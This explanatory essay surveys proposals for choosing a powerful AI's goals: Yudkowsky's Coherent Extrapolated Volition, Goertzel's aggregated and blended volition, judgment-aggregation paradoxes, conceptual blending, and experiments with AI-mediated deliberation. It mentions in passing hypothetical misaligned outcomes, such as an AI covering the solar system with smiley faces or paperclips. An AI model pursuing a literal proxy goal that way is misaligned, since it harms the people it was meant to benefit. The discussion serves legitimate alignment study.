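# Coherent Blended Volition: Goertzel and Pitt's proposal for blending human values

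## The problem of choosing an AI's goals, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Coherent Blended Volition (CBV) is a proposal about what goals to give a very capable artificial intelligence. Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, suggested that people with different values should blend them through long discussion, and that the resulting blend should guide the AI. Everyone involved would have to agree that the blend includes enough of what matters in their own view.

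CBV is a rival to Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV), an older idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 paper of the same name. He proposed that a machine work out what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed, and then act on the answer. Goertzel and Pitt wrote only a few paragraphs on CBV and defined it largely by contrast with CEV, so most of its background is an account of CEV.

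### The 2012 paper

Goertzel chaired the AI company Novamente and founded a conference series on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as broadly competent as a human mind. At the time, he and Pitt were building OpenCog, an open-source AGI framework, and applying it to game characters, robots and conversation. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) describes a later version, which also aims to reach and surpass human-level intelligence.

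Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), helped found OpenCog, and Goertzel held the title of Director of Research at the institute in 2008, according to the Alignment Forum's entry *Ben Goertzel*, by radical_negative_one and others. When Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Goertzel called it "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". By 2012 the two had come to disagree about method. The institute preferred to develop AGI in private, while Goertzel and Pitt distrusted any elite group that claimed to know what was best for everyone.

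Yudkowsky uses "Friendliness" to mean that an advanced AI acts with human benefit in mind. Goertzel and Pitt doubt that anyone can guarantee it. A mathematical proof would probably require large advances in several branches of mathematics. It would also require a formal definition of Friendliness, and moral philosophers have long struggled to formalize human morality. If the proof depended on the physical environment, someone would have to formalize that too, without a complete theory of physics. Goertzel and Pitt therefore aim only to make a new AGI "significantly more likely than not" to be Friendly. They concede that nobody can quantify how much their measures would help.

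Goertzel and Pitt propose nine measures. They name CBV in one paragraph of the introduction and discuss it more fully under the sixth measure, which is to foster deep, consensus-building exchanges between people with divergent viewpoints. The other eight are to build AGIs able to acquire several kinds of ethical knowledge, teach them ethics in stages, give them stable and hierarchical goals, keep their early self-improvement slow and closely supervised, link them to the "Global Brain" (humans, computers and networks regarded as one information system), create a mutually supportive community of AGIs, advance ethical theory alongside the software, and develop advanced AGI sooner rather than later.

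### Three problems

Two years earlier, in the blog post *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010), Goertzel had divided building a beneficial AGI into three problems. Designers must build a system that pursues its goals rationally, given what it knows. They must make those goals stable, so that the system still follows their spirit when it meets unfamiliar conditions or rewrites its own code. And they must find goals that would make an AGI good for people if it pursued them rationally and never lost them.

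CEV and CBV address only the problem of finding worthwhile goals, which Goertzel calls the problem of goal content. Even a perfect solution would not stop an AGI from reasoning badly or drifting away from its goals. Building machinery for pursuing goals doesn't solve the goal content problem either. OpenCog's virtual agents already had such machinery in 2012, but their goals were things like keeping up energy, reducing uncertainty and seeking company, which Goertzel and Pitt had not chosen to promote Friendliness.

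Neither Goertzel nor Yudkowsky thought that choosing an AI's goals was the hardest problem. Goertzel expected the OpenCog design to handle the rational pursuit of goals, and saw keeping those goals stable as the main open question. Yudkowsky ranked "choosing something nice to do with the AI" about midway in difficulty. He thought it was harder to design a goal system that does not accidentally wipe out the human species. For example, an AI trained to make people smile might end up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. But he also thought that a project could solve everything else and still fail at the choice of goals, just as most successful revolutions have failed at being nice. Researchers still treat that choice as a separate question. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) distinguishes the normative problem of choosing a target from the problem of finding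 out what people actually want, and from the problems that arise when the target changes over time.

### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky introduces his idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his "volition", because Fred would have asked for B had he known where the diamond was. Giving him box A would grant his request without helping him. Goertzel uses "volition" differently, to mean roughly what a person chooses, so in his usage Fred's volition is box A.

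In the example of the boxes, the step from decision to volition is very short. Yudkowsky then gives an example with a longer step. Suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and we want to determine his volition about the code of a Friendly AI. We would have to imagine a Fred who has had years of education and has faced moral questions that today's Fred cannot formulate. There are many such possible Freds, and they would probably write different AIs. Still, today's Fred already has some relevant wishes. Although he does not know what a paperclip is, he would not want anyone to build a machine that turned the solar system into paperclips.

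Yudkowsky called the procedure that leads from knowledge of Fred's mind to Fred's volition a "dynamic". He described what it should compute but did not claim to have one. He also gave three rough quantities for judging the result, which he expected to replace once he had worked out more of the theory.

*Spread* is unpredictability. If the best forecast is that Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, his volition about bananas is spread out. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when Fred would not want the banana if he got it but would complain if he didn't. *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the volition to Fred as he is now, and how firm the steps of the extrapolation were. At short distance, he would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At medium distance, he would need long education and argument before the conclusion looked obvious. At long distance,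 he would find it incomprehensible.

Yudkowsky thought that in ordinary life people should extrapolate one another's wishes only a short way, but he did not hold an AI to the same rule. If Fred has heard a friend's argument and still disagrees, "that settles it" for the friend, because humans extrapolate badly and are too fond of interfering in other people's lives in the name of helping them.

### The definition

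CEV applies such a dynamic to all living people. Yudkowsky's definition, which he calls poetic, has eight clauses, and he explains each one.

Under Coherent Extrapolated Volition, the AI should act on what we would wish if we "knew more" and "thought faster". The example of the boxes illustrates knowing more. Yudkowsky says that thinking faster also includes thinking better. For example, someone might plan to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week's thought would see, and prefer, a way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear.

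"Were more the people we wished we were" covers desires that people have but would rather not have, such as a hatred that their own ideals condemn. Yudkowsky distinguishes "human", what we are, from "humane", what we wish we were, and he wants the extrapolation to include that wish. This can make a person's volition harder to predict, because doubt about what kind of person to become may affect millions of later decisions. It can also make prediction easier, since someone who cannot choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City might, as a nicer person, predictably move to Australia.

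Nobody matures alone, so the phrase "had grown up farther together" requires the dynamic to model how people would influence one another, including the social forces that make them kinder.

The AI then acts only "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges". If the future depends on decisions humanity has not yet made, the AI should keep the options open and wait. It must also act only where "our wishes cohere rather than interfere", which requires some way of weighing one person's wishes against another's.

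The remaining clauses apply the procedure to itself. "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" means that before counting one of Fred's desires, the dynamic must determine whether Fred would want that desire to count. Yudkowsky again stipulates the meaning of "interpreted as we wish that interpreted", which refers to the dynamic's ability to rewrite or replace itself.

### Weighing agreement

Coherence, in Yudkowsky's sense, is strong agreement among many extrapolated volitions that have little muddle or spread. It grows with the number of people who agree, the strength of their feelings and how settled their philosophy is. Active disagreement reduces it, though muddled opposition counts for less. Yudkowsky did not intend a majority vote, so a strong, unmuddled preference among 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled one among 60%. He gives no formula for combining these variables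 and says only that they are matters of degree.

Yudkowsky also wanted a "no" to need less agreement than a "yes". Ruling out one narrow possibility is a small intervention because it leaves almost all of the future open, while steering humanity into one is a large intervention. Distance and uncertainty also matter. Suppose there is an 80% probability that our unimaginably distant future selves would set a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons that nobody alive could understand. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. A warning of future regret should be considered even when the reasons for it are obscure, but a positive instruction based on equally obscure reasons should meet a much higher standard.

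Two days after drafting these rules, he demoted them and left the correction in the published text. He had decided that they belonged to a finished society, and he now saw CEV as an "initial dynamic", a first program whose main purpose is to find out what humanity would like to replace it with. The replacement might be a better way of extrapolating volitions, a constitution, a legislative procedure, or no kind of Friendly AI at all. The programmers need not get the first program exactly right, but it must be well defined and good enough to answer that one very complicated question.

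Yudkowsky argued that such a program should contain as little as possible that is hard to undo. If every change requires a compromise, so does abolishing that requirement, and people may never get rid of it. He thought a sufficiently strong agreement should be able to rewrite the whole dynamic. The rules for weighing coherence might still appear in the first program, but only if they did not obstruct the rewriting, so the figures of 60% and 10% illustrate a rule he was no longer committed to. The same worry about irreversible steps led him to start from a collective volition rather than a separate one for each person. A collective can vote to let individuals go their own way, but he saw no way for separate individual volitions to redesign the rules governing their interactions.

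*Positive Alignment* (2026) classes CEV as an early version of "indirect normativity", the strategy of giving an AI a method for finding out what is worth pursuing instead of a list of things to pursue.

### Why extrapolate at all

Yudkowsky's main reason for going beyond people's present wishes, though they would be far easier to collect, is moral growth. Humanity has changed its mind about slavery, and within living memory about making black passengers ride in the back of the bus. He expected that some practice that now looks normal and harmless would appall later generations in the same way, and he wanted the AI to find it before they did. In a later Arbital page, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, he restates the case and imagines the ancient Greeks in the programmers' position. They would have told a superintelligence to bring about glorious deaths in battle, and everyone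 after them would have had to live under that goal.

Yudkowsky was equally worried about the programmers. He called them "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else, and he had no patience with colleagues who hoped to install a few great moral principles. Human psychology contains hundreds of drives. Even if programmers could use ten commandments to transfer ten of them to a machine, the AI would disregard the rest, and might keep people from harm at the cost of their liberty. Those schemes also included no way out if the principles proved wrong. CEV includes one by design, because if people would not want their extrapolated volition to run things, that volition would replace CEV or shut it down.

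Yudkowsky tested whether he was being fair by asking what he would advise al-Qaeda programmers who were writing a superintelligence and sincerely wanted not to ruin the future. Neither side could tell the other to adopt its values, but each could advise the other to distrust its present self, to extrapolate, and to include the whole world in the extrapolation. He hoped such a rule would also give people less reason to fight over who builds the first superintelligence. He acknowledged that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision," and that the programmers would still have influence because they would choose the starting point.

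In 2004 Yudkowsky warned that he might scrap CEV within a year, but he kept it as something to attempt later. Arbital presents CEV as a goal for an extremely advanced AGI whose makers are extremely confident that they can align it on complicated targets, and perhaps for a project's second AI. The first should probably be a "Task AGI", which carries out limited jobs. CEV would give an AI an open-ended mission to pursue on its own, it involves recursion, and even phrases such as "know more" are complicated and laden with values. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky called CEV "unworkable" for a first try at AGI because he thought that what the system would have to learn was too weird and complicated to teach it on one attempt, let alone to write out by hand. He thought the main alternative, an AGI that accepts human correction without wanting exactly what humans want, also looked unworkable,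 though less so.

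## From aggregated to blended values

CBV grew out of an earlier proposal, Coherent Aggregated Volition (CAV), which Goertzel published on his blog in March 2010. He defined CAV more precisely than he and Pitt later defined CBV. CAV starts from what people want and believe now, and searches for a single coherent set of goals and beliefs close to theirs.

### The search for a shared view

In *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, Goertzel treats goals and beliefs together because the meaning of a goal usually depends on beliefs. For example, the wish to please the spirits of one's ancestors makes sense only to someone who believes in spirits. He calls a goal and belief set a "gobs" (plural "gobses"). A person can hold several gobses to different degrees, and a gobs may contain contradictions.

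He then assumes some measure of the distance between gobses, and expects people to disagree less about this measure than about the gobses themselves. Given a population, CAV looks for one gobs that does well on four criteria: logical consistency, compactness, average similarity to the gobses people hold, and evidence for its beliefs.

Goertzel wrote no formula. A simple reconstruction would give each candidate gobs *g* a score:

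score(*g*) = *a* × consistency(*g*) + *b* × compactness(*g*) + *c* × similarity(*g*) + *e* × evidence(*g*)

Here *a*, *b*, *c* and *e* are weights, and similarity is the negative of the average distance between *g* and the population's gobses. CAV would select the candidate with the highest score.

Goertzel and Pitt illustrate the difference between CAV and CEV with the example of Bob Jones, who longs to kill all Martians but aspires to be nonviolent. CEV would disregard the longing because of Bob's aspiration, whereas CAV would drop it because few people share it and it doesn't fit into a compact, coherent model of human values. By the same reasoning, CAV might keep an ugly desire that was widespread and fitted well with people's other goals.

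Goertzel left much of the method open. He did not decide whether to weight the criteria or accept any "Pareto optimum", meaning a gobs that nobody can improve on one criterion without making it worse on another. Nor did he decide how to average the distances, which logic to use to check consistency, which computational model to use to measure compactness, how to measure evidence, or which optimization algorithm to use. He suggested choosing a distance measure that is compact and close to the measures people favor. But that requires a way to compare distance measures, and he thought taking the idea further would be overkill.

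Ed Porter, a reader, commented that the four criteria also leave out how much people care about each goal, although a minority's strong desire should sometimes outweigh a majority's weak one. Goertzel agreed that such details were important and left them for a longer write-up.

### Three judges and a tie

Goertzel suggested testing CAV on simple agents whose goals and beliefs are sentences in propositional logic, but he gave no worked example. *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* (Pigozzi 2025) describes a court case, taken from Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, that is small enough to calculate by hand. Three judges must decide whether a contract forbade an action (*p*) and whether the defendant did it (*q*). The defendant is liable if both are true, so the verdict is the judgment on "*p* and *q*".

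Judge 1 says yes to *p*, *q* and "*p* and *q*". Judge 2 says yes only to *p*, and judge 3 says yes only to *q*. Each judge is consistent, but the majority says yes to *p*, yes to *q* and no to "*p* and *q*", which is a contradiction. The table shows the number of judgments on which each possible group view differs from each judge's view, called the Hamming distance.

| Group view (*p*, *q*, "*p* and *q*") | Consistent? | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Total |
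|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, no (majority) | no | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| yes, yes, yes | yes | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| yes, no, no | yes | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| no, yes, no | yes | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| no, no, no | yes | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The majority view is closest to the judges' own views, but it is inconsistent. Three consistent views tie for next closest, and the defendant is liable under one of them but not under the other two. Similarity and consistency don't determine the verdict, so it depends on the other criteria and the weights.

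Compactness might favor liability, since "*p* and *q*" is shorter than "*p* and not *q*". But if the court had a basic term for abstaining from the action, judge 2's view could be stated without a "not" and judge 1's would need one. Evidence looks like a better tie-breaker. If the contract were found and contained no such clause, judge 3 would be right. But when people disagree about goals, there may be no such evidence.

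The weights matter even before the tie. Suppose the reconstructed formula gives a consistent view 1 for consistency and an inconsistent view 0, and leaves out compactness and evidence. The contradictory majority view then wins whenever similarity has more than three times the weight of consistency.

The result also depends on how one measures distance. Duddy and Piggins (2011), in *A measure of distance between judgment sets*, object that the Hamming distance counts some disagreements twice. For example, judges 1 and 2 disagree about *q*, and their disagreement about the verdict follows from that. Duddy and Piggins instead count the smallest number of logically coherent changes that would turn one view into the other. Judge 1 is then one step from each colleague, while judges 2 and 3 are two steps from each other. Judge 1's view has the smallest total distance, 2 against 3 for each of the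 others, so the defendant is liable.

Scholars have studied such cases since the 1980s. Kornhauser and Sager called the court's problem the "doctrinal paradox". A similar problem can arise whenever a group must take a position on several connected questions, and the philosopher Philip Pettit named this general version the "discursive dilemma". As Pigozzi explains, Franz Dietrich and Christian List proved that for a sufficiently rich set of questions, including the court's, no rule except a dictatorship meets four undemanding conditions. The rule must handle any combination of consistent individual views, produce a complete and consistent group view, respect unanimous judgments, and decide each question only from people's answers to that question.

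Computer scientists who work on belief merging avoid the impossibility by giving up the last condition, independence. They compare whole sets of judgments by distance, much as CAV does, and their methods can also combine goals and norms. But they usually require consistency, whereas CAV tries to maximize it alongside other criteria.

Without independence, people can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their views, for example by exaggerating on a questionnaire. Goertzel thought that CAV might become practical once computers could read human brains without surgery, which would presumably make lying harder.

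The choice of average does not affect the tie in the court case, but in other cases it can change how fairly the method spreads disappointment. Pigozzi compares an outcome at distance 2 from each of three people with one at distances 5, 1 and 0. Both total 6, so a plain average ranks them equally. Squaring the distances first gives totals of 12 and 26, which favors the first outcome.

Goertzel called these free parameters "a feature not a bug". He expected different groups to argue for different settings and end up with a family of goal sets. He also suspected that CEV would have just as many parameters if anyone specified it as precisely. Even if he is right, people who disagree about values can carry on the argument over the weights, especially if they can see which weights favor their side.

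### Why the name changed

By 2012 Goertzel and Pitt thought that "aggregated" was misleading, because people easily took CAV to mean the average of different views. The mistake is understandable because average similarity is one of the criteria, but finding the view with the smallest average distance is different from mixing the views. In the court case, each of the tied answers is one judge's entire opinion, and the other two judges each disagree with it on two of the three questions.

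The new name, Coherent Blended Volition, refers to the "conceptual blend" described by the cognitive scientists Gilles Fauconnier and Mark Turner. Goertzel and Pitt wanted to combine the most essential elements of people's views into a whole that is "compact, elegant and harmonious". They presented this as a clearer description of the idea behind CAV, but it also requires the people concerned to accept the result, and it allows the result to include something that none of them had thought of. The judges can only answer yes or no to fixed questions, whereas people who blend their views may change the questions.

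### How conceptual blending works

In *Conceptual Blending, Form and Meaning*, Fauconnier and Turner (2003) explain the theory with an imaginary boat race. In 1853 the clipper *Northern Light* sailed from San Francisco to Boston in 76 days and 8 hours. In 1993 a catamaran set out to beat that time, and a sailing magazine reported that its crew were "barely maintaining a 4.5 day lead over the ghost of the clipper".

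The two voyages are the *input spaces*, small packets of ideas that people put together as they think and talk. Each contains a boat, a course, dates and a series of positions. The *generic space* contains what they have in common, a voyage from San Francisco to Boston, and lets the reader match boat with boat and day with day.

The reader then carries only some elements of each voyage into a third scene, the *blended space*. Fauconnier and Turner call this *selective projection*. The reader keeps both boats and the course but drops the 140 years between the voyages, so in the blend the boats leave San Francisco on the same day.

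The blend now has *emergent structure*, meaning features that neither voyage had. Putting the boats side by side creates a new relation between them. From what she knows about races, the reader adds features such as a leader, a rival and the excitement of the crew. She can also imagine how the race continues. Because the blend remains connected to the two real voyages, she can draw true conclusions from it, such as that the catamaran has been faster so far.

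The two voyages fit together easily because they are the same kind of event. Fauconnier and Turner call a blend "double-scope" when its inputs have different organizing ideas and it takes essential parts from both. They think such blends can resolve clashes between very different inputs. CBV would need this kind of blend, since people with opposed values often disagree about what a question is about.

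The main criticism of the theory is that it is hard to test, an objection associated with the psychologist Raymond Gibbs and his article *Making good psychology out of blending theory* (2001). Fauconnier and Turner do list principles for good blends, such as preserving useful relations from the inputs and holding together as a unit, but they say that these principles often compete. One can usually find a principle that explains a known blend, but predicting which blend people will form is much harder. The theory also describes how people create meaning. A blend can be vivid and coherent without being fair to anyone, so Goertzel and Pitt had to add the requirement of acceptance.

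### Computing a blend

To make a computer blend concepts, programmers have to specify steps that the theory leaves vague. The computer scientist Joseph Goguen represented concepts as logical theories and blending as a way of combining them. According to *3/2-Institutions* (2017), a European project called COINVENT built on his work and produced a system that its researchers demonstrated in mathematics and music.

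*An Argument-based Creative Assistant for Harmonic Blending* (2016) describes one such method, which invents chord sequences. The program starts with two chord transitions and generalizes their descriptions step by step until it finds what they share. Along the way, it combines the generalized versions into candidate blends. It then fills in missing details from background knowledge about music and ranks the candidates. In *A computational framework for conceptual blending* (2017), Eppe, Maclean and colleagues use logic programming to search for the common features. Ranking raises a difficulty that CAV also has, because somebody has to decide what makes one candidate better than another.

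Language models can attempt blends without such explicit rules. *Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?* (2025) tested whether they could identify properties that appear only when two concepts combine, such as the whiteness of a peeled apple. All the models were worse at this than at identifying properties that disappear, such as the apple's redness. People did better than the models on the new properties.

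Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*, set a more open-ended task. They gave 35 language models and 75 people random pairs of things, such as photosynthesis and bread, and asked them to find an abstract structure that both things shared and then invent a blend. The models found a valid shared structure 43.4% of the time, and the people 12.8%. When the models found one, they described a coherent blend 97.1% of the time.

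The hard part was finding the generic space. For photosynthesis and bread, Claude Fable 5.1 proposed a porous material whose air pockets come from living gas exchange, which is true only of bread. Attempts to resolve disputes about values can fail in the same way when one side proposes a "common ground" that the other does not recognize. In 37.3% of the models' blends, at least two properties were also nearly identical to those in another model's blend of the same pair. However, language models judged the answers, and nobody in the study had a stake in concepts like photosynthesis and bread, so the results are weak evidence of whether people would accept a blend of their own values.

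### Blending two sets of values

Goertzel and Pitt give no detailed example of blended values, but an invented dispute can show what they seem to mean. In it, conservationists and villagers must agree on goals for an AGI that will manage a forest. Each side names four things it considers essential.

One proposal is a split, in which the AGI fences off the old trees and the river as a reserve and leaves the young woodland for the villagers to log. Another is a blend, in which the villagers are paid to guard the whole forest. They govern it, live on their wages and gather fallen branches for firewood, but they fell no old trees.

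| Essential | Split | Blend |
|---|---|---|
| Conservationists: the old trees stay standing | kept | kept |
| Conservationists: the river stays clean | kept | kept |
| Conservationists: animals can roam the whole forest | lost | kept |
| Conservationists: nobody earns money from the forest | lost | lost |
| Villagers: families can make a living from the forest | kept | kept |
| Villagers: families can gather firewood | kept | kept |
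| Villagers: the village governs the whole forest | lost | kept |
| Villagers: people may sell timber from the old trees | lost | lost |

In Fauconnier and Turner's terms, the generic space might be a forest that both sides want their grandchildren to have. The blend takes protection from the conservationists' view, and livelihood and self-government from the villagers'. It also adds a paid guardian, a role that neither side had asked for and that removes the need for a fence.

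The split keeps two of each side's four essentials, and the blend keeps three. Goertzel and Pitt do not say how many are "enough". If two are enough, both proposals pass, and the requirement of acceptance gives no reason to prefer the blend. If three are needed, only the blend passes, and if all four are needed, neither does. Counting is also crude because it treats all essentials as equal. A conservationist who believes that money defiles a sacred forest might reject the blend even though it keeps three of her four essentials.

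### Who has to agree

Goertzel and Pitt give two versions of what may be called the acceptance condition for a blend. In their introduction, they say a blend is "broadly acceptable" only if the parties agree "to some extent" that it includes enough of the essential elements of their views. Later they say that when everyone will have to live with the blend, as with a peaceful way out of apartheid or a humanity-wide CBV for an AGI, "everybody has to agree" that it captures enough of the essence of their own view.

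The introduction's wording allows for lukewarm agreement, and a "party" could be a group that accepts a blend despite some dissent among its members. The later wording appears to give every individual a veto. That might be manageable in a village, but in a goal system meant to serve all of humanity, one person could block a blend that billions of others accept. A veto would also reward people for exaggerating what is essential to them. The introduction's looser wording avoids that deadlock, but someone has to decide who the parties are, who speaks for them and how much dissent to tolerate.

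Suppose all the villagers and nearly all the conservationists accept the plan for paid guardians, but three conservationists will not tolerate anyone earning money from the forest. The plan could go ahead under the introduction's wording, but the three could block it under the later wording. They could also block the fence, since the villagers would be selling timber on their side. Goertzel and Pitt do not say what goals the AGI should follow while both plans are blocked.

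## How people would produce the blend, and whether such methods work

Goertzel and Pitt never give a step-by-step procedure for CBV, but two of their nine measures, linking AGI to the Global Brain and fostering consensus-building exchanges, together imply one. Someone collects people's values and brings together those who disagree. The participants work with a moderator to explore possible futures in detail until they arrive at a blend. The blend then shapes the AGI's top-level goals.

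### From questions to a blend

Goertzel and Pitt suggest collecting values by asking people directly and recording their ethical reactions to real and imagined situations. Brain imaging might one day help. They also point to tools that governments and companies were already using. In 2007 the New Zealand Police invited the public to help draft a new Policing Act on a wiki, and marketing departments were using software to summarize the mood of social media.

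Such tools produce a collection of separate opinions, but a blend requires people to engage with their opponents. Goertzel and Pitt saw three obstacles to this on the internet of 2012. People sought out others with similar interests and avoided those with radically different views. Tweets of 140 characters and brief Facebook posts encouraged skimming. Search engines and personalized feeds showed people content that fitted their existing beliefs.

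Goertzel and Pitt wanted people who would not normally meet to talk at length about difficult ideas, including feelings. Their model was the work of the Canadian facilitator Adam Kahane, who has opponents imagine possible futures together in great detail. They expected this to create emotional bonds and loosen each side's abstract ideas about the dispute. It might also produce blends that nobody would reach from a single point of view. In the forest dispute, for example, the two sides might follow one village family and one stand of old trees through the next twenty years before returning to the question of whether money defiles a forest.

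A moderator would remove insults so that people felt safe enough to say what they thought. Some would still disagree, but they would know where their values diverged. Goertzel and Pitt suggest that an AGI could moderate. It could also run a Delphi panel, a method used in forecasting and public policy. Anonymous experts submit their views, a facilitator summarizes them and identifies the conflicts, and the experts respond in another round. An AGI could handle far more experts than a human facilitator could, and could choose them for their differences. Since few people have time to study every decision, the AGI could consult "personal profiles or shadows of our beliefs" on routine matters and the people themselves on contentious ones.

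The blend is supposed to help make an AGI trustworthy, but people would need to trust an AGI to help them make the blend. The moderator could be a weaker system than the one that receives the goals, and Goertzel and Pitt want the discussion tools ready before the first very powerful AGIs. In 2010, Goertzel suggested that an AGI built to please people might invent the brain scanners CAV needed. Tim Tyler, commenting on *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, replied with a similar objection, that this was "assuming a solution to the problem that needs to be solved".

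### Goertzel's change of mind

In CBV, people combine their goals and beliefs themselves, rather than supplying them to an optimization algorithm as in CAV. Goertzel and Pitt thought human collaboration was a better way to define collective values than machine optimization. They also expected that developers could build good discussion tools much sooner than software that could carry out CEV's extrapolations.

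This made the proposal depend on something Goertzel had doubted two years earlier. In the comments on *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, Ed Porter argued that society would need more collective intelligence before anyone could aggregate its wishes on a large scale. Goertzel answered that he saw little hope of raising it dramatically through education or "Web 5.0 technology", because the obstacles lay deep in human motivation and emotion. He thought only technology that modified the brain or connected to it directly could do that. He also thought a powerful AGI running CAV could get something valuable from people as they were, because common human goals and beliefs are similar to one another compared with the full range of possible ones.

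The two positions do not strictly contradict each other. People may be able to agree on a blend without a dramatic rise in collective intelligence, and in 2012 Goertzel and Pitt still called the task a significant challenge. But if Goertzel was right about human motivation, the problem is worse for CBV than for CAV, because CAV did not require people to understand one another.

### Mont Fleur

Goertzel and Pitt credit Kahane's method with helping to end apartheid peacefully. The exercise behind that claim took place in 1991 and 1992 at Mont Fleur, a conference center outside Cape Town. According to Global Business Network's later reprint of *The Mont Fleur Scenarios*, a 1992 newspaper supplement, 22 prominent South Africans met there for three workshops of three days each. They included Trevor Manuel and Tito Mboweni from the economic planning department of the African National Congress (ANC),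 an economist from the rival Pan Africanist Congress, a trade union official, and executives from Shell and the Chamber of Mines. They started with 30 stories about the country's next ten years, threw out those that were implausible or inconsistent, and agreed on four:

- *Ostrich*: the government fails to negotiate a settlement and remains unrepresentative.
- *Lame Duck*: there is a settlement, but the transition is slow and indecisive.
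- *Icarus*: an elected government spends too much too soon, and the economy collapses.
- *Flight of the Flamingos*: sustainable policies bring democracy and growth that starts slowly and includes everyone.

The team presented the scenarios to more than fifty groups. F. W. de Klerk, the president, reportedly said, "I am not an Ostrich."

Mont Fleur is an awkward precedent for blending values because, as Kahane writes in his introduction to the reprint, the core of a scenario conversation has "no place" for positions or values. Participants had to persuade one another that a story could happen, whether or not they liked it. One story, in which the Chinese Red Army helped to liberate South Africa, failed that test. Keeping values out may be why the method worked, since opponents could agree that a policy would fail without agreeing on what they wanted instead. The team accepted a market-oriented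 economy as necessary for the next decade. Some members saw it as a way to keep socialism alive for later, and others hoped it would lead to a freer market. They agreed to differ about where the economy would eventually end up, which is the kind of question that an AGI's top-level goals would have to settle.

Kahane makes only a modest claim about Mont Fleur's part in the political settlement, saying that it "did not resolve the crisis" and was one of dozens of forums that helped give South Africans a common vocabulary. The government had released Nelson Mandela and legalized the ANC 19 months before the first workshop. In *Scenarios of change in South Africa*, Galer (2004) describes Mont Fleur as one of four main scenario projects of the period. Companies sponsored the other three, two of which reached audiences of at least 25,000 and 45,000 people.

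The case that Mont Fleur influenced the ANC's economic policy is stronger. Galer, a former scenario planner, cites several accounts in which it helped to change the minds of leading policymakers. But the most detailed study relied mainly on interviews with participants, who had reason to think well of the exercise. Critics thought the scenario projects served big business. Patrick Bond complained in 1993 of "carefully handpicked participants" who cared more about reaching a deal than about good analysis. Galer left the question of whether the scenarios had built a political consensus at all to further research.

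The Inkatha Freedom Party, an important dissenter in South African politics, took no part in Mont Fleur, and Kahane thought its absence diminished the project. The project is good evidence that opponents who are ready to talk can produce something together, but it can't show whether those who stayed away would have accepted the result.

### Group statements written by a machine

Several experiments show how far software can help people agree on a text, although none tested CBV. The largest resembles a Delphi panel with an AI facilitator. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a system built at Google DeepMind and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Up to five people privately write their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts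 many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each person would rank them. The system treats these predictions as votes. The participants then rank the leading statements themselves, write private criticisms of the winner, and rank a set of revised versions.

This is a hybrid of CAV and CBV. An algorithm searches for a text close to everyone's opinions, as in CAV, but people can judge the result and object to it. In the United Kingdom, 5,734 people took part. In 75 groups, one member acted as mediator, with some training and the promise of a bonus. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time.

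Another figure is a closer measure of CBV's requirement that people find enough of their own view in the blend. When asked what best expressed their current view, participants chose the final group statement over their own original opinion in about two thirds of rounds. In one set of groups, the share whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%, so most groups stayed divided. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions did not move closer together.

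The results for minorities were mixed. The average minority made up 29% of its group, and Tessler and colleagues estimated that its opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. These weights measure where a text lies between two opposing positions, not whether people in the minority recognized their own view in it. After the discussions, opinion also moved toward the majority more often than toward the minority.

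The hardest test was an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population. It discussed nine questions, and opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of them. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, but views on Brexit did not change. Tessler and colleagues point out that people can endorse a statement because it fairly describes their disagreement. That may be a good outcome for an assembly, but an AGI given such a statement as its goal could not determine from it what to do about Brexit.

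*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a later paper by Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), discusses what might go wrong in larger groups. A system that simply sought the widest approval might produce short, bland statements. They propose instead seating 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would look for agreement at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the clusters. They had not yet tested this. They also concede that participants who never talk to one another miss the trust and empathy that a conversation can build, which is much of what Goertzel and Pitt hoped to gain from exploring scenarios.

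Others object to the aim of consensus itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes an argument by Volpe that Habermas never wanted discussion to be steered toward consensus. CBV needs some agreed result, so it can't avoid this objection entirely. A system trained to maximize approval may smooth over a disagreement that people would do better to keep.

### Asking which value is wiser

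Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, started from people's values instead of their opinions on policy. They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three difficult messages to a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. GPT-4 then interviewed participants about what a chatbot should pay attention to when answering, and summarized what they cared about on a "values card". If someone offered a slogan, GPT-4 could ask what good thing the slogan was meant to protect.

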